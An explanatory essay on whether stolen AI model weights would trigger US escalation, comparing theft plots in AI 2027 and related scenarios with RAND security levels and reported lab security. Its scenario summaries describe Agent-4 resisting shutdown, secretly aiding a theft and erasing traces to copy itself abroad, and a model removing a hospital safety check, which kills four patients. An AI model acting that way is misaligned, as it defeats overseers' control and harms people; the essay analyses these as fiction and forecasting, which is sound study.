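# Stolen AI model weights as a trigger for US escalation in AI scenarios

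## Model weights, laboratory security and scenario writing

The theft of an AI model recurs in scenarios about the future of artificial intelligence. In the usual version, Chinese intelligence copies the most capable model of a leading American company. The company notices and tells the White House, which locks down the laboratory, brings in military and intelligence staff and pushes the American programme to go faster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets such a theft in February 2027. It is unclear how often a real theft would lead to this whole sequence. A company might never notice, or might notice and keep quiet. Investigators might fail to identify the culprit, and even a fully informed government might only order tighter security.

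### What model weights are

A language model is a very large mathematical function. The computer converts text to numbers and multiplies them by a long series of other numbers, called weights, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, software compares the model's predictions with the real continuation of a text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions better, repeating this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights based on the model's scores on tasks. The term "model weights" refers to the file that holds all these numbers.

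A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses the same figure for a leading model.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The final training run is the smaller part of the cost of developing a model, however. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research. Final runs also took a minority of this spending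 at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (23%) and Z.ai (12%). Salaries are an additional cost. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, the research group Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49% of development cost.

Budgets have grown considerably since then. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had computing costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they exceed what was spent on any one model's weights. But if even a modest share goes to research, a thief who copies a weights file today gets the results of a programme costing billions of dollars a year, including the benefit of failed experiments the thief never had to run.

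A thief cannot do much with the weights alone. RAND listed two further requirements, computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into. An expert may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, so keeping it secret offers little protection. The computing power needed depends on how widely the thief wants to use the model. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so serving a handful of users is cheap. Running thousands of copies at once as automated researchers, the use that gives the model its military and economic value in *AI 2027*, requires data centres full of specialised chips. The stolen copy also becomes outdated as the owner continues training.

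A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so no missing file reveals the theft. The company cannot recall the copy, monitor what users do with it or refuse their requests. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a top model by 2024, arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Weights theft, secrets and distillation

People use "stealing a model" for acts that share little besides a motive. One of these, weights theft, is the unauthorized copying of the file that contains a model's weights. The copy is complete and runs immediately on suitable hardware, and the thief doesn't need to know how to train a model.

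Algorithmic secrets are the methods and design knowledge used to build a model. An employee who moves to a rival lab can take them without carrying any documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, stresses how small such knowledge can be. Participants in its workshop thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Dean compares two terabytes of weights with about one kilobyte of valuable secrets, a paragraph or two of text. He puts the ratio at around a million, but his figures give two billion.

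A thief can use stolen model weights immediately. Stolen research secrets, such as better training methods, are useful only to someone with chips, data and good engineers, but they improve every later model that person builds. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival with a strong AI programme could gain more from a steady supply of secrets than from any one set of weights.

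Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone does it against the owner's terms. Denain and Wu mention a case disclosed by Anthropic, in which MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. The weights stay on the owner's servers, and the imitator needs its own model to train and chips to train it on.

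These categories overlap somewhat. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, and in 2024 RAND counted distillation among the ways of attacking a model's weights. But the distinction matters a lot for the theft plot. Secrets leak over years through conversations and job changes, and distillation happens through the same interface that paying customers use. Weights theft is the most likely of the three to happen on an identifiable date, so it is the natural choice for a writer who needs a turning point.

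### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Nevo and colleagues wanted companies and officials to have a common measure of how well a laboratory protects its weights. They interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies and six government information security specialists, and drew up two matching scales. The scales grade attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defences by security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can keep out most OC3 attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

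| Attacker class | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
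| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, and the same pattern repeats from OC3 to OC5. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders. An insider such as a disgruntled researcher has almost no budget but already has a badge and a password. RAND put the two groups together because guarding against either takes a similar investment.

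For theft by a rival state, the most important distinction is between the top two classes, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimated that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. A laboratory at SL4 could therefore expect to stop most of a foreign agency's routine operations but still lose its weights if that country's leaders made stealing them a top priority. Scenario writers usually have such a top-priority theft in mind.

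RAND also words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. In 2024 the researchers judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Except when used to serve customers, the weights would have to be kept on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security.

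Each security level is defined by which attackers it keeps out. RAND listed protective measures for each level but offered them as benchmarks, and warned that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A laboratory with excellent software defences is still not secure if it has forgotten about a second copy of the weights. The experts also rated the chances of a single operation, and a state that can try again has a better chance of succeeding at least once.

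All of this rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed least about the upper levels, which matter most here. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. "SL4" and "SL5" are therefore best read as rough labels, useful for saying that one laboratory is better protected than another but much less useful as guarantees.

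Dean tightened the definitions for *AI 2027*. A laboratory is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months. He added a parallel scale for secrets, on which the laboratory must keep an attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable kilobytes from the past month. The same company can score quite differently on the two scales. Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level two for weights in December 2024. He considered secrets significantly harder to defend because about a thousand employees at such a company had broad access to them and could probably reproduce them from memory.

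### What a scenario claims

A narrative scenario is a forecast in the form of a story. The writer picks one of many possible paths, dates its events, and gives enough detail for readers to say where they think it goes wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the decision-makers in a crisis. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also call the result "one of many possible futures".

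The two descriptions are compatible, because the most likely single path can still be unlikely. For example, when the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, fell somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the co-authors suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he expected events to move more slowly about four times in five. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the story is unrealistically smooth. Including a few of the strange interruptions found in real history would make the story more lifelike but less probable, since any particular interruption is unlikely.

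This has an awkward consequence for a plot about theft. A rival who takes a model unnoticed has the same file as one who sets off an alarm, but only the alarm gives the American characters something to react to. An unnoticed theft enters such a story merely as unexplained Chinese progress. When a scenario contains a prompt and unmistakable detection, then, it is hard to tell from the text alone whether the authors thought that likely or needed it to get to the next chapter. Evidence from outside the story has to settle it, and for that the plot needs to come apart into separate claims:

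1. Theft: the rival state copies the weights.
2. Detection: the company learns that someone has taken them.
3. Notification: the federal government learns of the theft, from the company or by its own means.
4. Attribution: investigators reach a judgement, in private or in public, about who did it, and hold it with a stated degree of confidence.
5. Response: Washington acts, either by repairing security or by escalating, which means raising the stakes with the rival state through steps such as sabotage or military moves.
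6. Faster racing: the United States speeds up its own AI development because of the theft.

Real events need not follow this order. An intelligence agency might find the stolen model on a foreign network before the company suspects a theft, and a laboratory can tighten its security without knowing who broke in. The full plot still needs all six steps. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would occur about one time in four. At 90% each, it would occur slightly more than half the time.

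Even if every event in a scenario happened in sequence, that would not show that the theft caused the US escalation. A trigger is an event without which the response would not have come, or would have come much later. Calling weights theft the trigger is therefore a claim about what Washington would have done that year without the theft, and a scenario that follows a single path does not describe that.

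## How published scenarios tell the theft

In *AI 2027*, the events leading to the theft begin in mid-2026, when China's leader overcomes his suspicion of software companies and commits the state to advanced AI. Of the scenario's two fictional companies, China's DeepCent is about six months behind America's OpenBrain, and China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The government starts merging its AI companies around DeepCent and gathering new chips at a single site beside a nuclear power plant. But OpenBrain already uses its model, Agent-1, to speed up its research, while the Chinese models are weaker and help less with research. Chinese intelligence therefore puts more effort into its plans to steal OpenBrain's weights.

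### Beijing's one chance

In the story, Chinese spies have been taking research secrets from OpenBrain for years. The weights are harder to steal because they fill several terabytes on a well-guarded server, and OpenBrain's security has by now reached SL3, the middle level on RAND's scale. Chinese planners think they can steal them with the spies' help, but perhaps only once, because they expect OpenBrain to notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, when OpenBrain's defences may be too strong.

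Much of the later plot depends on this short debate. The planners assume OpenBrain will notice the theft, so they have little reason to work slowly and carefully. Kokotajlo and colleagues accordingly describe a quick theft, "fast but non-covert", which is also the kind most likely to set off an alarm. If the planners had believed they could stay hidden, they might have preferred a slower operation that left them free to come back for the next model, but nobody in the story raises that option.

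In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies wait before stealing a model from OpenBrain. By January 2027 the company has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its work on algorithms and which it updates every day. OpenBrain does not release the model. According to a footnote, 250 people know its full abilities. Of these, 200 work for OpenBrain and 50 for the government, mostly in the White House, the defence and energy departments and the federal cybersecurity agency. There are also several spies in the project, many of whom work for Beijing under pressure, for instance because they have family in China.

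### From the briefing to the alarm

In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Its executives volunteer the briefing because they think only the executive branch could still stop them, and they suspect that officials would hear about the model anyway. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at it than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI moves from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities, behind whatever crisis is current. Someone suggests nationalising the company. The President receives a memo of options, listens to advisers from the technology industry who oppose the idea, and puts off any major step, only adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of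 Defense.

Those requirements come too late to prevent the theft. China's leaders recognise Agent-2's value and order their agents to steal it. The thieves use an insider's access, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable".

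Nearly everything in the set-up helps news of the theft reach the government quickly. OpenBrain has a defence contract and has just briefed the government, so its leaders know whom to call and are no longer hiding a model from it. Fifty officials already know what Agent-2 can do and need no explanation of why its loss matters. OpenBrain detects the theft and notifies the government in a single morning. Dean is more cautious in the story's security supplement, where he expects the US government to find out within a month. He based this forecast on a small workshop poll, whose result he adjusted slightly upwards.

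AI 2027 gives two different accounts of whether the monitoring works during the theft. In the main story, it detects the theft, which leads to a call to the White House that morning. In a box beside the main story that explains how the theft is carried out, the attackers either fool the live monitoring or switch it off. Both accounts could be true if one system failed and another caught the transfer, or if the alert came after the file had already left, but AI 2027 doesn't specify which. Attackers who could defeat the monitoring for two hours might have been able to defeat it altogether, in which case no one would have called the White House that morning.

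Attribution gets even less space. The "unmistakable" signs point to a state, and in the same box Russia also tries to steal the model at the same time and fails. The President retaliates against DeepCent two paragraphs after the alarm, and in between no one investigates, gives a level of confidence or proposes another culprit. Readers have good reasons to suspect China, which has the motive, the chips and a network of spies inside the company, while Russia has no notable AI project that could make much use of the model. But a president would presumably want stronger evidence before attacking the most important technology project of another nuclear power. No one publicly accuses China in the chapter, so the judgement that it was responsible apparently stays inside the government.

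### Security repairs and retaliation

The White House puts OpenBrain "on a shorter leash" and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team, whose first job is to prevent another theft. OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres, though closing all of them would be safest. It keeps the links between data centres that train a model together, because they have to exchange its weights quickly, and adds more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. By May, according to a footnote, repeating the February operation would take more than three months, partly because the newer Agent-3 is such a large file. OpenBrain still can't be sure of stopping a top-priority Chinese operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident that they would see China preparing one. Dean expects moving from SL3 to SL5 to take about a year, even as a top priority of the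 government.

In *AI 2027*, the President retaliates for the theft by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China by then has 40% of its AI computing power at a new site that it has cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. Meanwhile, DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running on its mixed and often inferior chips. Within about a month, with help from Agent-2 itself, the model runs almost as efficiently as it does in the United States.

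Dean estimates that American attacks slow DeepCent's research by only 3% in April 2027, but by 10% in August and 40% in December, while Chinese attacks never slow OpenBrain by more than 5% that year. He also has both countries making minor attempts to corrupt each other's training data in 2026, so in his account the theft intensifies a contest already under way. He expects attackers to hide at first, because a lasting fault can disrupt the other side's project for weeks or months. Hiding makes sense for sabotage but fits awkwardly with retaliation, because a punishment can hardly deter a government that doesn't notice it.

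In May the contract with the Department of Defense requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreign employees, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers lose their positions, the last group because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. The clearances respond to worries about algorithmic secrets rather than to the theft, since officials think the weights are secure enough for now. They only partly solve the problem, because one spy keeps reporting to Beijing until August, when the government catches the spy by wiretapping employees.

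In August, the White House takes much harsher measures. It tightens restrictions on chip exports, plans how it might take over the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, and asks the Pentagon for a plan for military strikes on Chinese data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute these measures to officials' fear of how fast AI is progressing, rather than to the theft. Officials have by then realised that AI systems are doing most of the work of AI research.

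In *AI 2027*, the President hears about Agent-2 in February and declines to do anything major. China steals it later that month, and the President then sends in military staff and authorises attacks. This near before-and-after comparison is the scenario's best support for calling the theft a trigger, but it covers only the first round of escalation, which accomplishes little. The steps that come closest to war follow six months later, and a White House alarmed by the speed of AI progress might have taken them even without the theft.

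### A smaller American lead

The usual plot ends with a faster race, but the story is vaguer about this than its reputation suggests. The theft "heightens the sense of an ongoing arms race", though no one in the government orders OpenBrain to speed up. OpenBrain does make rapid progress in March, but the reason given is that thousands of copies of Agent-2 are working on its research, which they would have done without the theft. The new security rules, if they affect the pace at all, slow it slightly.

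The theft matters mainly because it shrinks the American lead. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026 and is two months behind in August 2027, even though a chip shortage limits its progress to half of OpenBrain's pace. In the autumn, researchers at OpenBrain find evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and they ask for a pause. Those who want to continue reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

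AI 2027 has two endings, which split when a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In one, the committee votes six to four to continue, and in the other, six to four to slow down. The theft, the stolen model and the two-month gap are the same in both, so in this scenario the smaller lead is a reason to race that other considerations can outweigh. In the slower ending, two of the ten members vote the other way, which lets public pressure and fear of the model prevail.

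The summary published alongside *AI 2027* is milder than the story and does not mention cyberattacks or forces near Taiwan. In the summary, the theft leads to more government involvement with OpenBrain and worsens competitive pressure by reducing the American lead. The government also "separately" wanted more control over the company. If the summary covers the parts of the plot that its authors consider essential, the story may not need the retaliation.

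### A second scenario with two thefts

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* from the same nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The main changes are that OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists when its makers try to shut it down. The timeline stays the same, including the theft of Agent-2 in early 2027. Because the second scenario reuses the first's forecast of the theft, their agreement adds little evidence.

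In this scenario, China again has spies in the leading American companies and again steals Agent-2, in an operation that is "not subtle". The scenario does not specify how long the company takes to notice, who informs the government or how anyone identifies the thief. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three companies and puts stricter security requirements in their contracts, but it does not launch cyberattacks or move forces. The companies comply with the new rules and keep racing because each fears that slowing down would mean losing to the other two, whereas *AI 2027* attributes the pressure to race in part to China.

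Later in the same scenario, a fatal accident brings at least as much government intervention as the loss of the best American model to China. One of the American models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The White House sends more federal staff to the AI companies. Congress passes a law that makes the companies hand over their most advanced weights to the Department of Energy for testing, and it spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

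The second theft happens in October. By then Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's security and has goals of its own. It expects OpenBrain to shut it down and wants a copy of itself at DeepCent, a Chinese company whose model it hopes will become an ally. Chinese theft attempts are common, so Agent-4 lets the next one succeed and removes the traces. OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft, and the Chinese hackers don't know they had help.

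In a departure from the usual plot, China has overtaken the United States by early November, partly because the American government has ordered OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4. Washington still does not know about the theft, but American intelligence has learned that DeepCent has a far better model than it had two months earlier, and AI becomes the administration's top priority. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor with a more trustworthy model. More than 300,000 automated researchers then work on improving that model.

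In this scenario, the United States races harder because of a theft that no one has detected, as officials react to the stolen model's effects. A theft can therefore speed up the race in two ways. Officials may learn of the theft and respond to it, or they may respond to the rival's visible progress once the thief puts the model to use, perhaps without ever learning the cause. The second way is slower and depends on how much the thief can do with the weights. It also gives officials no particular reason to punish anyone, since rapid progress by a rival laboratory is not an attack.

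The October theft depends on an AI system that is superhuman at hacking and wants the thieves to succeed, so it is poor evidence of how well a human team could hide a theft today. It does show that the authors themselves can write a plausible story in which the United States escalates without ever detecting the theft.

### Works that leave out the theft plot

The fear that China will steal American model weights predates *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American investment in AI would not matter if China could steal the weights or the key research secrets. He complained that laboratories which expected to build the most powerful weapon in American history were comparing their security with that of "random tech startups". *AI 2027* links to the essay's security chapter, so these two works are also related. Aschenbrenner's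 warning supports the claim that a theft could happen and would be damaging, but by itself it isn't evidence about whether the US would detect the theft, identify the culprit or retaliate.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) involves no theft of weights. It describes two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China. In the worse one, Chinese companies are only a few months behind in 2028, thanks to smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and large-scale distillation of American models. American policymakers fail to close these loopholes, and no sudden event prompts them to act. Anthropic competes with these companies and argues for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Still, the scenario shows how China could get about as close as the theft brings it in *AI 2027*, without a break-in for the United States to detect.

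The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction, so it is no evidence of how its authors expect a real theft to unfold. In it, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that under the plan AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. A rival would then not need to steal research secrets, and the weights would be the main thing left to steal. Axios also reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, so its theft plot has reached at least one person who might have to help decide how to respond to a real theft.

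### The thefts compared

The table lists Dean's forecast separately from the story it supports because the two differ on how soon the government finds out. "Not told" means that the account of the theft does not specify that detail.

| Account | Thief | Thing stolen | Time to detection | Certainty about the culprit | US answer | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, February 2027 | Chinese intelligence, with an insider's help | Weights of Agent-2 | The same morning | "Unmistakable" that a state did it; how officials settle on China is not told | Military and intelligence staff at OpenBrain, cyberattacks on DeepCent, forces moved around Taiwan | DeepCent is two months behind by August, which becomes an argument against a pause |
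| Dean, early 2027 | China | Weights of Agent-2 | Government learns within a month; company's own detection not told | Not told | Government help with security over about a year; growing sabotage | China narrows the American lead significantly |
| AI Futures Project, early 2027 | China's cyber forces | Weights of Agent-2 | Not told, though the theft is "not subtle" | Not told | Military and intelligence staff at three companies, stricter contracts; no retaliation told | DeepCent builds its next model on Agent-2; American companies mainly race each other |
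| AI Futures Project, October 2027 | China's cyber forces, with secret help from Agent-4 | Weights of Agent-4 | Still undetected in November | None, as no one knows of a theft | None to the theft; government concentrates computing power after seeing Chinese progress | China takes the lead and the United States speeds up |

Most of the gaps concern how the theft is detected and attributed. Every account names the thief for the reader, but none describes how American officials identify the culprit. Only *AI 2027* gives a time for the company's detection of a theft. The accounts describe the White House's response in much more detail, which is understandable in stories about competition between governments. But that response makes sense only if officials know what happened and who did it, which readers have to take on trust.

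### The plot as an argument

Of these accounts, only *AI 2027* covers the whole sequence from alarm to retaliation. Without the invented names and dates, its plot amounts to the following argument.

1. China can copy the weights of a leading American model before American laboratories are secure enough to prevent it, and has enough chips to gain a real advantage from the copy.
2. The company discovers the theft within hours or days.
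3. The White House learns of it soon afterwards, from the company or from American intelligence.
4. Officials become confident that China was responsible, and they do so while the stolen model is still close to the best available.
5. The President takes hostile measures against China, in addition to ordering better security at home.
6. The confrontation, or the smaller American lead, makes the United States develop AI faster or reject a slowdown that it would otherwise have accepted.
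7. Without the theft, the President would not have taken those measures and the United States would not have raced harder, or both would have happened much later.

Therefore, the theft of an American model's weights would trigger US escalation and a faster race.

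## Whether a rival could take the weights, and what it would gain

The security part of the first premise is fairly well supported. Reports from 2026 suggest that American laboratories could not reliably stop China from stealing a leading model's weights. How much China would gain is harder to judge, because it depends on how much research the model can do, how many chips China can run it on, and how soon the owner trains a better model.

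### Security at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviewers had placed both companies at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. A laboratory at SL3 can keep out most criminal syndicates but not a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' security spending does not match the risks they describe, that they could do much more, and that the government should make them do it.

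Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, since outsiders can miss defences, though they can also miss weaknesses. But Anthropic had conceded the main point in its August risk report. As Faisal recounts, the company described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine several software flaws unknown to the software's makers, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other leading developer meets the standard of protecting against them either.

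The gap on insiders is older than the August report. Anthropic's own security standard, ASL-3, which is separate from RAND's SL3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers, meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company widened the exclusion in May 2025 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The thieves in *AI 2027* use an insider's access, and Anthropic does not claim its standard would stop that kind of operation.

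An attacker that is out of scope can still face defences. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to try. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws that let security researchers reach its private code in a 2026 test, according to *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026).

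These reports fit the scenario's forecast well. In April 2025 Dean predicted that the leading American company would be at level 3.3 for weight security in December 2026 and 3.8 in April 2027. The decimals shouldn't be taken too seriously, particularly because Dean defines the levels more strictly than RAND does, but he got the general level right. If he was wrong, he slightly overestimated security. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting models that companies use only internally, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

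Security is unlikely to improve much by February 2027, when the fictional theft takes place. Rosen recommends measures that include isolating systems from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Both could slow research, as Mehta points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A company risks falling behind if it accepts the delay and its competitors do not. Dean published the results of a November 2024 security workshop, where 17 of 27 respondents thought no company would reach SL5 without both legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that even a government budget of over $100 billion could get a laboratory to SL5 within six months.

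AI is also making attackers more capable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* reports that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Ten professionals with good AI tools may now be able to do what took a much larger team in 2024, so an SL3 rating may overstate a laboratory's security. Defenders have AI tools too, and it isn't clear which side gains more.

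In the same workshop poll, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030, and two disagreed. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about theft more than most, and the question covered theft by any state, over a period ending almost three years after early 2027. Still, China could probably steal a leading model's weights in early 2027 if its leaders made this a top priority. The chance that a single attempt would succeed is harder to estimate, because an SL3 rating means only that nobody should count on the defences holding.

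### What the copy would add to Chinese research

In *AI 2027*, China wants the weights mainly because the model can do AI research. The scenario uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up that research. A company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Agent-1 gives OpenBrain that multiplier in early 2026, and the scenario estimates that stealing the weights could speed up China's research by nearly 50%.

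The benefit to China's AI programme as a whole would be smaller, because the multiplier applies only to work on algorithms. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from additional computing power, which stolen weights would not provide. If work on algorithms goes 50% faster and computing power grows as before, overall progress is only about 25% faster. The gain would be smaller still because China would already be using AI assistants that speed up this work. Dean gives DeepCent a multiplier of 1.15 in December 2025, so switching to Agent-1 would speed up its work on algorithms by about 30% and its overall progress by about 16%.

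DeepCent would gain much more from Agent-2. The model triples OpenBrain's pace on algorithms, while DeepCent's own models multiply its pace by only 1.5 at the end of 2026. If DeepCent could use Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain does, its work on algorithms would go twice as fast, and its overall progress would be about 60% faster. This gives the fictional Chinese planners a good reason to wait for a better model, even if they might face better defences.

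Real models are close to these numbers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster by August, but not yet twice as fast. Dean forecast a multiplier of exactly two for the leading company in December 2026. A thief who took Anthropic's best model in August would therefore have less than doubled its research speed, and the gain would be even smaller after subtracting the help that Chinese models already give. The economic case for a theft becomes much stronger if AI research speeds up in 2027, as it does in the scenario.

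A shortage of chips also limits the gain. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, DeepCent has trained Agent-2 further and uses nearly all of China's AI computing power, which is about 10% of the world's. OpenBrain has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent progresses at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because of this shortage. Its multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

The theft has cut DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two, but DeepCent has more research to catch up on than before because AI has made OpenBrain's research faster. In the first half of 2026, AI multiplied OpenBrain's research speed by between 1.3 and 2, so six months of its work equalled 8 to 12 months of research without AI. Between June and August 2027 the multiplier rises from 10 to 25, so two months of work equals 20 to 50 months without AI.

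The argument that a pause is too risky because DeepCent is only "two months behind" also makes the situation sound more urgent than it is. At half OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two, or somewhat less if its research speeds up.

### How a stolen model loses value

OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy is slightly out of date by the next morning. The copy loses more value when OpenBrain finishes a successor. DeepCent needs about a month to run Agent-2 efficiently on its own chips, and by then OpenBrain has Agent-3. The table compares Agent-2's multiplier of three when it was new with OpenBrain's multiplier later in 2027.

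| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain's multiplier | Agent-2's original multiplier as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 100% |
| March | 4 | 75% |
| June | 10 | 30% |
| August | 25 | 12% |
| September | 50 | 6% |

An unchanged copy of Agent-2 would be of little use in the race by late summer. DeepCent reaches a multiplier of 10 in August because it keeps training Agent-2, using it for research and receiving research secrets. A country without the chips and engineers to do this would gain much less from the same weights.

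The decline would be slower if AI progress were slower. *AI 2027* says the advances it describes for 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. The drop from 100% to 12% would then take around three years instead of seven months, and a stolen model would be useful for much longer.

A stolen copy also loses value when other companies catch up on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that it significantly increased the incentive to steal the company's weights, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. By the end of September, Anthropic had found hacking abilities of the same class in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). A thief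 who stole Mythos in April just for hacking would have had less than six months before a similar tool was available for free.

But six months can be long enough to do serious damage. A model that can find flaws in important software doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears, though defenders may use the better model to repair the flaws. A stolen model therefore loses value faster for a country trying to win a research race than for one that wants to break into poorly maintained computers.

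### Secrets and imitation as cheaper routes

If weights are hard to steal and soon out of date, China might do better to concentrate on stealing algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen secrets could save a rival years of work. The experts they consulted thought recruiting informants and exploiting careless staff were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Dean also thinks a fairly amateur attempt costing a few thousand dollars might obtain important insights. He predicted that OpenBrain's protection of secrets would be at level 2.4 in December 2026, almost a full level below its protection of weights.

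Secrets are especially useful to a country that is short of chips. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a laboratory using year-old methods needs almost three times as much computing power as one using current methods.

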